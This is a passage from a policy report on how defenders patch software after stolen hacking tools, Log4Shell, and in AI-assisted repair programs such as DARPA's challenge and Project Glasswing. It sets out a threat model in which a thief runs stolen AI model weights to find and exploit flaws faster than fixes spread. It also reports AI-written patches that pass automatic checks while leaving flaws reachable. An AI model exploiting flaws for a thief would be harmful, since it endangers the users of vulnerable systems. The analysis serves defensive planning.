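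FireEye discovered the theft of its hacking tools after an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Staff looked into the alert and learned that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation almost around the clock, according to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.* (Mandia, 2021). On December 8, roughly two weeks after the alert, the company announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen tools from its *red team*, the staff who imitate attackers to test customers' defences with their permission.

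The stolen FireEye tools ranged from simple scripts to complete attack kits. Many were already public, and none contained a zero-day (FireEye, 2020). The company did not know whether the thief wanted to use the tools or publish them, so it prepared for both.

FireEye published hundreds of detection rules with its announcement. These are patterns that security software can use to recognise the stolen tools. Mandia later put the number at more than 500. FireEye had already shared the rules with partners, including the Department of Homeland Security, and the partners had built them into their own products. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, also used the information to protect its customers. CISA's alert, *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), pointed defenders to the rules. FireEye must have written much of this material in the two weeks before it went public, while the thief may still have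 thought the theft was undetected.

Detection rules can protect a machine whose owner has not patched, but they become less effective over time. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit* warned that some of FireEye's rules would work only for a short time. A rule that depends on an incidental feature of a program, such as the wording of an error message, stops working if the thief changes that feature.

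FireEye also published a list of flaws for defenders to fix first. According to SecurityWeek, it contained 16 publicly known flaws in products from Microsoft, Adobe, Citrix and four other companies. Two weeks later, the security company Qualys searched the systems of its 15,700 customers and found 7.5 million unpatched instances of these flaws, an average of nearly 480 per customer.

In a Qualys article, *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach*, Paturi (2021) traced 99.84% of these openings to eight of the flaws, all in Microsoft products, and more than 99% to five, one of which had a CVE number from 2016. Someone with limited time could therefore have ignored half the list and still closed nearly all the openings. But the remaining 0.16% came to about 12,000, and a single one may be enough for an attacker. Qualys's figures do not show how much patching the announcement caused, because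 they include no count from before December 8.

Nobody appears to have used the stolen tools. CISA had no reports of misuse on the day of the announcement, and Mandia told Congress on February 26, 2021 that FireEye had still seen no evidence of any. This only weakly supports FireEye's decision to go public, because the tools added little to what a skilled state attacker could already do, and the attacker may never have intended to use them or may have used them undetected.

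### Quiet and public warnings compared

If the victim privately warns one software maker, the thief learns nothing until the fix comes out. Even a fix in a routine monthly release doesn't show who reported the flaw, and Microsoft chose not to name the finder in March 2017. A thief who held EternalBlue would have seen that it was becoming less useful, but not whether the NSA had noticed the theft. This secrecy gained little, because the Shadow Brokers had already announced in January what they had. After that, silence about the theft mainly kept the people who had to install the update from learning of the danger.

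When FireEye announced the theft, it revealed to the thief that it had discovered him and which of the stolen tools defenders could now recognise. FireEye did not yet know how he had got in. It then took apart the software on its own servers and found that he had come through a doctored update of SolarWinds' Orion software. FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12 and the public on December 13. The thief had used the same update to break into dozens of other organisations, which did not know it. He had five days between FireEye's first announcement and the public disclosure of the update to hide his tracks or copy what he wanted.

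The two cases only partly support the idea that public warnings should get more fixes installed by giving organisations a reason to hurry and managers a reason to approve the interruption. Hundreds of thousands of machines remained vulnerable after the quiet March update, and also after the April publication, which reporters covered widely four weeks before WannaCry. In the NHS, two months of direct alerts were not enough. FireEye's list drew attention to flaws that organisations had neglected for months or years, but millions of instances were still unpatched two weeks later. Publicity probably helps most where someone also checks whether the fixes were installed, as researchers did after Heartbleed, using lists of machines to email operators who were slow to patch.

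If the thief does not know he has been detected, the better course is to begin quietly and go public when the fixes are ready. Announcing a zero-day before there is a fix leaves defenders with little to do and gives the thief a reason to use it at once. During the quiet phase, the developer could warn software makers, prepare detection rules and look for the thief in other networks. The developer should go public once the fixes are out because the fixes reveal the flaws anyway and defenders need to know how urgent they are. The NSA and Microsoft completed the quiet phase but did not issue the public warning. FireEye did both, although it ended the quiet phase before it had found the thief's other victims.

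The quiet phase would be harder to maintain after a model theft. The NSA could deal with Microsoft alone, but a model finds flaws in the products of many companies and volunteer projects, and each new recipient could leak the news. Mandia asked Congress for a confidential channel for a small group of "first responders" to share such information quickly, with legal protection for companies that report a breach. He argued that without such a channel, the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity keeps victims silent.

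Defenders would also have to plan for the thief giving the model away. After the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, other groups used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. If a thief put a model's weights on a public website, nobody would have a reason to stay quiet any longer.

### A finite list of losses

The NSA and FireEye could both work out what they had lost. Microsoft could respond to the April publication within a day because it had twelve named exploits to check, and a single update had blocked the four most urgent ones. FireEye could name 16 flaws that its stolen tools exploited. An organisation that had fixed everything on these lists was permanently protected from those attacks.

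No such list exists for a stolen model, which finds new flaws for as long as someone runs it. The developer can run its own copy and record the flaws that copy finds, but it can't see which flaws the thief has found, and it is hard to estimate how many remain unfound. Detection rules would also help less, because FireEye's rules recognised particular programs, whereas a model can write a new program for every attack.

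The list of most urgent flaws would also keep changing. Qualys could tell its customers to start with eight flaws because all 16 were known from the beginning. After a model theft, each new batch of flaws might include one worse than any in the last, and organisations would have to interrupt their work again to install the fix. Defenders would have to continue until new searches found few serious flaws, and then search again whenever a software maker released new code.

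## Log4Shell, 2021: fixing a flaw buried in other software

When a serious flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j, whereas FireEye's customers had known that they ran Microsoft products. Log4j is a free, open-source component that keeps a program's log, a running record of what the program does and what goes wrong. It dates from 1999, and Java programmers use it so that they don't have to write their own logging system. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit.

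The flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, let an attacker take control of a server over the internet without a password and without anyone at the other end clicking on anything. The US government's vulnerability database rated it 10 out of 10 for severity. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that one in ten digital systems was vulnerable.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major cyber incidents. The Board found that Log4j's volunteer developers had accepted the faulty feature from an outside contributor in July 2013, and that the flaw then went unreported for more than eight years. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught it. The Board concluded that a reviewer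 with the right experience could have caught it, but that the project had no means of getting one.

### Why organisations could not find it

Software makers build their products from ready-made components, which contain other components. A program's *dependencies* are the components it needs to work. Customers rarely see what is inside the finished product. Apache had no list of users to warn, because anyone can download Log4j without giving a name.

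An outside test like the one for Heartbleed could miss Log4j, which often ran on machines behind the public-facing one, such as a server that processes what visitors type into a website. CISA's emergency directive on Log4j, *ED 22-02* (2021), warned that these inner machines could be vulnerable even if the website itself contained no Java. CISA therefore told federal agencies that scanning was not enough and that they should also compare their software with a list of affected products and search by hand.

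A *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program, should in principle show whether the program contains Log4j. The Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, but none reported having used them to find Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often left out version numbers, so computers could not search them reliably.

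Some copies of Log4j were also missing from programmers' lists of their software's dependencies. The software security company JFrog searched public Java packages and warned in its *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* that anyone who checked only declared dependencies could overlook vulnerable applications. JFrog sells scanning tools, but it released the ones for this search to the public.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Log4j now comes with a machine-readable list of its own components. A hospital that wants to know which of the products it uses contain Log4j still needs lists from the makers of those products.

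### One fix, many releases

Suppose a hospital runs a program for scheduling appointments. The program uses a toolkit that produces reports, the toolkit uses a connector that fetches data from a database, and the connector uses Log4j. The delays in this table are invented.

| Layer | Work needed | Days taken | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j | Volunteers release a repaired version | – | 0 |
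| Database connector | Its maintainer switches to the new Log4j, tests the result and releases it | 3 | 3 |
| Reporting toolkit | Its maintainer does the same with the new connector | 7 | 10 |
| Scheduling program | The company does the same with the new toolkit | 14 | 24 |
| Hospital | Staff install the new program at the next planned interruption | 7 | 31 |

Nobody in this example takes more than two weeks, yet the hospital remains vulnerable for a month after the fix. If the toolkit's maintainer has abandoned the project, the fix never gets past day 3. The scheduling company can sometimes skip the wait by specifying a newer Log4j in its own Java program, which overrides the version set by the lower layers. This works only if the company knows that its product contains Log4j and the old connector works with the new version.

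Google (2021) measured how common such chains are in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. On December 16 it counted 35,863 affected packages, more than 8% of the collection. It later corrected this to just over 17,000, or about 4%, because the original CVE entry had wrongly included a second part of Log4j. Even 4% is unusually high, since the average flaw announced in the collection affects 2% of packages and the median flaw less than 0.1%.

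In Google's first count, more than 80% of the affected packages did not use Log4j directly. In most of them it was five levels down in the chain of dependencies, and in some it was nine levels down. If each level took a week to update, a fix would take five weeks to pass through five levels, and the organisations that run the finished products would still have to install it.

Maintainers moved quickly by the standards of the field. In less than a week they had fixed about 13% of the packages in the first count, and by December 19 a quarter of those in the corrected count had a fixed version. But Google found that only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in the collection had been repaired. It also published a list of 500 affected packages on which many others depended, so that volunteers could start where a repair would unblock the most work. A surge coordinator could draw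 up such a list for all widely used components before any theft, because it depends on which packages rely on which others, not on which flaws a model finds.

### Sixteen days from report to release

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache decided an embargo would be impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. Its volunteers worked on the repair in public, as they did on everything else, and from November 29 anyone could read the proposed changes on the project's website. On December 6 the volunteers posted a trial version of the repaired program but did not issue a warning with it.

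On December 9 the Chinese security company BoundaryX posted about the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, with a partly blacked-out picture of a working attack. Chen alerted Apache, and reports of attacks soon appeared on Twitter. Apache moved up its release, publishing the repaired version on December 10. Because the post discussed the trial version, the Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw from the repair. The Board could not confirm this because BoundaryX did not answer its questions.

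After a theft, developing fixes in public would be much more dangerous, because the thief could use the model to spot them days before any user could install them. Open-source projects would need somewhere private to prepare fixes.

One technology company saw someone use the flaw over two days starting December 1, more than a week before it became public. The company thought this looked like a test of the demonstration that Chen had sent to Apache. The Board, which also examined classified information, found no other sign of use before December 9. Another company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public, whereas the first recorded Heartbleed attack came more than 21 hours after that flaw's publication.

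The publicity also led researchers to examine Log4j closely, and they found more flaws, including one in the repaired version that again let attackers run their own code.

| Flaw announced | What an attacker could do | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|
| December 10 | take control of a server | 2.15.0 |
| December 14 | run his own code on a server | 2.16.0 |
| December 18 | put a server out of action | 2.17.0 |
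| December 28 | run his own code, if he could already change Log4j's settings | 2.17.1 |

Staff who had spent the weekend installing 2.15.0 had to start again on Tuesday, as did every maintainer in a chain like the hospital's. The Board heard about "patching fatigue" and confusion over which version was safe. In a surge, defenders could avoid some of this by using the model to check each repaired version before its release, though this would add a short delay.

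### China's 48-hour reporting rule

Chen's report to Apache seems to have got his employer into trouble. Since September 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners can then see them. These partners include a company that has worked for the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The rule therefore lets Chinese intelligence learn of a flaw before a fix exists.

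The Chinese government told the Review Board that Alibaba had reported Log4Shell to the ministry on December 13, 19 days after Chen told Apache. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* reports that the ministry had already heard about it from someone else on December 9. According to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), state-backed media said on December 22 that regulators had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for sharing security information. The suspension was for six months.

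It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. Israel Defense's *An Alibaba security analyst discovered the Log4j flaw*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that companies must disclose flaws in their own software but that the rule only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. Log4j belonged to Apache, but the Review Board noted that the duty to disclose would have covered any Alibaba product containing it. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. The Chinese government did not answer the Board's question about the penalty, and its statement called Alibaba's discovery and report "worthy of recognition".

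In this case the rule probably gave Chinese hackers no advantage, because Alibaba told Apache first and told the ministry only after the leak. The penalty gives the next company a reason to report promptly. Some people also feared that the rule would discourage Chinese researchers, who find many of the world's software flaws, from reporting them to foreign software makers. Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in these reports and found a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected, though they had only about a year of data since the rule took effect.

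The two-day reporting duty is still in force, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says it covers every flaw report a software maker receives, so a private warning from a surge coordinator would count. If the thief worked for the Chinese state, the company's report to the ministry could reveal to him that defenders were searching for flaws and which ones they had found. The coordinator could keep the secret by not warning any company with a duty to report, but those companies' customers would then have no fix ready on the day of release. Alternatively, the coordinator could warn these companies less than two days before the release, so that their reports reached the ministry at about the same time as the public got the fix.

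Other governments also collect flaws for their own use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The main difference, according to Cary and Del Rosso, is that companies in the United States report flaws voluntarily, and to each other.

### The emergency response and its cost

CISA published its first notice on December 10 and added the flaw the same day to its *KEV catalogue*, a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and that federal agencies must fix by set dates. On December 13 it opened a public list of affected products, which was the closest substitute for a customer list, something Apache never had. Researchers, software makers and the Dutch government's cyber security centre contributed to it, and anyone could propose an addition.

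CISA issued the emergency directive on December 17. Agencies had until 5 pm on December 23 to identify every system that accepted data from the internet and check its software against the public list. If they found the flaw, they had to install an update, apply a temporary protection or take the software off the network. They also had to assume that attackers had already broken into the affected systems, and look for the intruders. They had until December 28 to report what they had found and done. CISA later closed the directive and moved the remaining work to its standing rules for the KEV catalogue.

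The six-day deadline was short, but agencies could only install updates that existed. CISA acknowledged that agencies depended on each product's maker and that many products still had no update. The directive covered civilian agencies but not the Pentagon or the intelligence services. In a separate notice, CISA (2021) could only recommend that all other organisations read the directive.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had more power over companies. In January 2022 it announced that it would pursue firms that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data from the Log4j flaw. The Review Board heard anecdotes that the FTC's threat prompted a lot of patching.

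CISA also worked with companies through a new group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and in shared chat channels. Members sent CISA 17 analyses of attacks days before they were published. Outside these channels, researchers, software makers, journalists and several governments issued so much advice, some of it replacing earlier advice, that defenders had trouble working out what to trust. Many also could not tell attackers from researchers scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. In a surge, a coordinator could reduce this confusion by doing the scanning itself and publishing the addresses it scans from.

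The Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had people ready to act. Few organisations were this well prepared. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, the equivalent of about 16 people working full time for a year. The work delayed other tasks, including fixing other flaws, and left staff exhausted.

A surge might uncover a hundred flaws in buried components. If each took such a department only a tenth as many hours as Log4Shell, the total would be 330,000 hours. The total would probably be lower, because much of the Log4Shell work went into finding out what software the organisation had, and a department that keeps a good inventory needs to do that only once. This is a strong reason to make the inventory before a theft.

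### Less damage than expected

By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack through Log4j on critical infrastructure, although it had expected to find serious harm. Overall, it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. US intelligence agencies told the Board that their own analysis did not contradict its findings.

Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Security companies reported break-ins by state hackers, criminals demanding ransoms, and criminals using victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. The threat was smaller than the number of attempts suggests, because part of the traffic came from researchers. Akamai judged that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources.

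Defenders deserve some of the credit. Many organisations protected themselves before updates were available by blocking suspicious traffic or disconnecting machines. Israel's cyber agency recorded about 3 million attempts to exploit the flaw and told the Review Board that it had dealt quickly with those that succeeded because it had assigned dedicated staff to critical infrastructure. But the response does not fully explain the outcome, because many systems stayed vulnerable. About a year later, the security company Tenable found that 72% of organisations were still exposed, according to Cloud Wars.

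The flaw was buried deep in other software, which probably hindered attackers too. Outsiders could not easily tell which products contained Log4j or whether they could reach it in a particular one. Many attackers tried the same attack everywhere, but reaching the less obvious systems took separate work on each product. A thief with a capable model could automate much of that work, so defenders should not count on the same protection after a theft.

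Some damage may also have gone unrecorded. Most victims did not have to report break-ins, many organisations did not record whether an attacker had used Log4j, and nobody kept a central tally. IBM describes later CISA alerts that Iranian hackers had entered a network through an unpatched server and that Log4Shell was among the flaws Chinese state hackers used most. The Board's finding is good evidence that there was no visible catastrophe in the first seven months, but much weaker evidence about espionage.

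### Vulnerable copies still in use

The Board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". The best later figures come from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central. A year after the disclosure, one in four Log4j downloads was still of a vulnerable version. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts the share for 2025 at 13%, or more than 42 million downloads. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, an earlier tally for the same year, reported shares ranging from 8% to 29% in the ten countries with the most software developers.

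The 42 million downloads are a poor measure of how many machines are vulnerable. Many companies have automated systems that fetch every component again each time they assemble a program, and Sonatype found that some organisations downloaded the same files more than 1,000 times in a week. A few neglected systems could therefore account for a large part of the total. The figure also leaves out programs that nobody has reassembled since 2021, which may still be running. Sonatype sells tools for managing components and so benefits from concern about the problem, but its numbers do show that people were still building new software with a well-known flaw four years after the fix.

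Less famous flaws fare worse than Log4Shell. Sonatype selected four other Java components with fixes available and counted nearly 1.8 billion avoidable downloads of their vulnerable versions in 2025. One of them, commons-lang, is fixed only in a newer generation, and moving an old program to that generation requires someone to adapt the program's code and test it again.

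## Machine-written fixes: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and later tools

A few people wrote the fixes for Heartbleed and Log4Shell by hand. A surge could require hundreds of fixes at once, far more than volunteers could write in a few weeks. AI tools can now write many of them. The largest public test of such tools was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised it with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research.

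### The final of August 2025

Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and fix flaws for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers planted 63 flaws in code from 24 open-source projects. They modelled most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh so that an AI model could not recall the answer from its training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

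The competition awarded three to six points for a working patch but only one or two for proof that a flaw existed. Points fell the longer a team waited, and a team that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only the case its own team had seen could fail.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and fixed 25%. Some reports of the final give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

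Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task is any successful submission, including a mere proof that a flaw exists, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they fixed. This probably overstates the cost of a fix, because the teams were all working on the same flaws and the money also paid for searching for them.

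The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, and all the patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

Many failures in the final had little to do with writing code. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and Team Atlanta, the winner, built most of its lead after that. In a patching surge, engineers could restart a crashed system, which the rules of the final forbade. But the organisers had also supplied every scored project with build tools and a ready way to run tests. Defenders would have to prepare these for many other programs, preferably before a theft.

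### How a tool checks its own fix

A repair tool usually starts with an input that triggers the fault. It runs the program on that input to confirm the fault, changes the code and rebuilds the program. Then it runs the same input again to see whether the fault is gone, and reruns the project's own tests to see whether anything else broke. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes another check, removing the patch to confirm that the fault returns. If it doesn't, something other than the patch, such as a broken test set-up, may have made the fault disappear.

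*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one repair system, calls a patch that passes the usual checks "plausible" rather than correct. Such a patch can block the input that triggered the fault but leave other routes to the flaw open. It can also stop the fault by disabling something users need, and the tests will miss this if they don't cover it.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a function in the programming language PHP that makes a list of values between two limits. The function crashed when one of the limits was of the wrong type. PHP's developers fixed the crash while still allowing one limit to be a number and the other a number written as text. A more cautious patch would reject that mixture. Both patches stop the crash and pass the tests that existed before the fix, but the cautious one would break any program that relies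 on mixed limits.

### How often a passing fix is wrong

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler tools the 63 planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. The tools were Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and a small agent made for patching, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them. The other agent produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and reviewers found no correct patch for 26 of them. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

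The models cost $341 to run, and the human review of 110 cases took two person-weeks. At that pace, reviewing patches for 1,000 flaws would take about 18 person-weeks. Large software companies could manage this easily, but it would be much harder for a project with two volunteers, who would also lack the organisers' notes on each flaw.

Newer models do better. Le and colleagues tested three generations of Claude on 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. They checked each patch against tests the model had not seen, which the project's developers had written for their own fix.

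| Model | Patches that stopped the known fault | Patches that also passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about one in three of the patches that stopped the fault failed the developers' tests. Some of these may still keep attackers out, because the tests also check that the program behaves as the developers intended. Anthropic's Mythos models are stronger and would probably score higher.

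The most worrying result for a surge comes from *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), in which one AI agent patched a known flaw and a second agent attacked the patched program. In 41 of 101 runs, the patch blocked the original attack but the second agent found another way to exploit the same flaw. A thief with a capable model could try this against every emergency fix.

Defenders can run the same attack before they release the patch. When Iranmanesh and colleagues sent each successful attack back to the patching agent, the final patches blocked an average of 85% of a separate set of attacks, up from 78% for patches written in one pass. The cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09, a trivial amount in an emergency. The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might write better patches but also find more ways around them.

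Other studies give very different error rates, largely because they use different tests and different tools:

- Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws, including those that failed the basic checks. Only 24.8% were fully correct.
- The tool in *CodeMechanic* (2026) produced 51 patches that stopped the known attack. Reviewers found that 17 of them broke something the program was supposed to do.
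- *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on 877 patches for general bugs that had passed a first set of tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of them, or 8%, were wrong.

People also write incomplete fixes, as the volunteers behind Log4j did in December 2021. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on automated repair, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% don't fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 flaws they studied. Maintainers later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Machine-written patches should therefore be compared with hurried human ones, which may also be incomplete.

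In an emergency, an incomplete patch is more dangerous than one that breaks a minor feature. Users will notice a broken feature and complain, and the developers can fix it the following week, but organisations that install an incomplete patch wrongly believe they are safe. A surge coordinator with few reviewers should therefore have them first check whether attackers can still reach the flaw.

### Repair tools in use

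Google DeepMind announced its repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. The company's announcement, *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), reports that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the agent's security fixes in six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. CodeMender can also rewrite old code to make a whole class of flaws harmless. In the image library libwebp, it added safety checks that would have blocked a flaw attackers used against iPhones in 2023. Such rewrites could protect a program even against flaws that only the thief has found, though they take longer than a single repair.

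In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to companies and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs by running them on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Projects written in C or C++ can now receive a tested patch along with the report of a memory flaw (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google engineers still review each patch during the trial period. In the version for companies, the customer's developers approve every change, according to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026).

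OpenAI released Codex Security, its tool for companies, in March 2026. By April it had helped to fix more than 3,000 critical flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI open sources Codex Security CLI*. In a programme for open-source software called Patch the Planet, OpenAI works with Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's final. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to search a project, check the findings by hand and write patches with the maintainers. In the first week they proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had already accepted 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of the changes were new tests and features, not security fixes.

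Anthropic's equivalent for businesses is Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Claude Security ran on Opus 4.7, the newest model in Le and colleagues' study, so some of its proposed fixes were probably wrong at first. Anthropic did not say how many the companies had to correct.

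### Why companies patch faster than volunteers

Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source code took two weeks on average to patch. Anthropic says patch times differed for Claude Security because its customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

A company can order its staff to stop other work and install a fix. Its programmers know what the code is for, and they don't need to negotiate with an outsider over whether the flaw is real or when to publish it. If the program runs only on the company's own servers, updating them protects every user. A volunteer maintainer may receive the same patch from a stranger after he has worked all day at another job. He has to check it on behalf of thousands of users and keep it secret until the release.

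In a surge, defenders could therefore patch companies' private code fastest. But fixing one company's code protects only that company and its customers, so defenders would need to put much of their effort into shared components such as Log4j, where patching is slower.

### What maintainers think of machine-written patches

Maintainers who welcome these patches value them for saving work. One who took part in Patch the Planet said the findings "came with working patches that only needed minor tweaks", according to Trail of Bits. Another said earlier security audits and an extensive AI search had missed some of the flaws. These comments come from the programme's own website, so they are probably more favourable than average. The speed is easier to verify, as the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and accepted fixes for eight privately reported flaws within hours.

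Other maintainers object that bad patches take time to read. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-generated patches have "net-negative value" once maintainers have spent time checking them. Some projects restrict AI-written code, and Google doesn't send patches to those that do. Maintainers also have to maintain the patches they accept. Trail of Bits admitted in *Celebrating our 2025 open-source contributions* (2026) that its engineers can submit a fix and move on, while the maintainers are still looking after it a year later.

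Much of this objection is to unchecked work, which experts can filter before it reaches the maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. By the time of a later tally, maintainers had accepted 472 of the 679 patches written in Patch the Planet, and most of the rest were still open. But even with leading models and paid engineers, the programme was finding problems much faster than it was fixing them. Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in all, and 1,376 of them still had no patch.

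### After the patch exists

A maintainer who accepts a patch still has to release it, often for several versions of the program, because many customers stay on older ones. The older code may differ so much that the patch can't be applied as written. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tested tools that adapt a fix to an older version. The best one produced a patch that stopped the attack and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. In the other nine, someone would have to adapt the patch by hand or leave customers on the older version exposed.

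Releases also have to wait for other people. In 2026 OpenAI and its partners took two months to coordinate the response to critical flaws in PHP, even though OpenAI had AI tools and security companies available to help. They used part of that time to prepare protections that organisations could use from the day of disclosure.

Installation takes longer still. Even if a machine had written every code change in the Log4Shell hospital example in 45 minutes, most of the testing and the wait for scheduled downtime would have remained. The hospital could save time by skipping its own tests, but a faulty update might then cause an outage.

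## Project Glasswing, 2026: chosen defenders search first

Project Glasswing is the closest anyone has come to a patching surge. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that only selected defenders could use it. The defenders searched for flaws in their own products and in widely used open-source programs, then fixed what they found or reported it to the maintainers.

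The programme began before anyone knew of an attacker who had the model, so the defenders could keep to ordinary disclosure deadlines and consider maintainers' requests for more time. After a theft they would have to move faster, though maintainers would have a stronger reason to drop other work. Glasswing's results are therefore a guide to how quickly people repair such flaws when there is no emergency.

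### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine they could connect to. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video program that many other products contain, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had repaired these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before the announcement.

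Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and thought some might release them without effective safeguards. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put this 6 to 12 months away. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to stop the public from misusing Mythos Preview, so it let defenders search first.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting its model as remarkable, so outside assessments matter. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

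If Epoch AI is right, a stolen model would help a thief most in turning known flaws into working attacks, which would leave organisations less time to install each fix after its release. Epoch AI's view would also mean that defenders needn't wait for special access to start searching for flaws. Anthropic says that models already on general sale can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

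### Who got access, and when

The first group had eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations. The named partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Many had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, including the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

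On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the countries were all friendly to the United States and included Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

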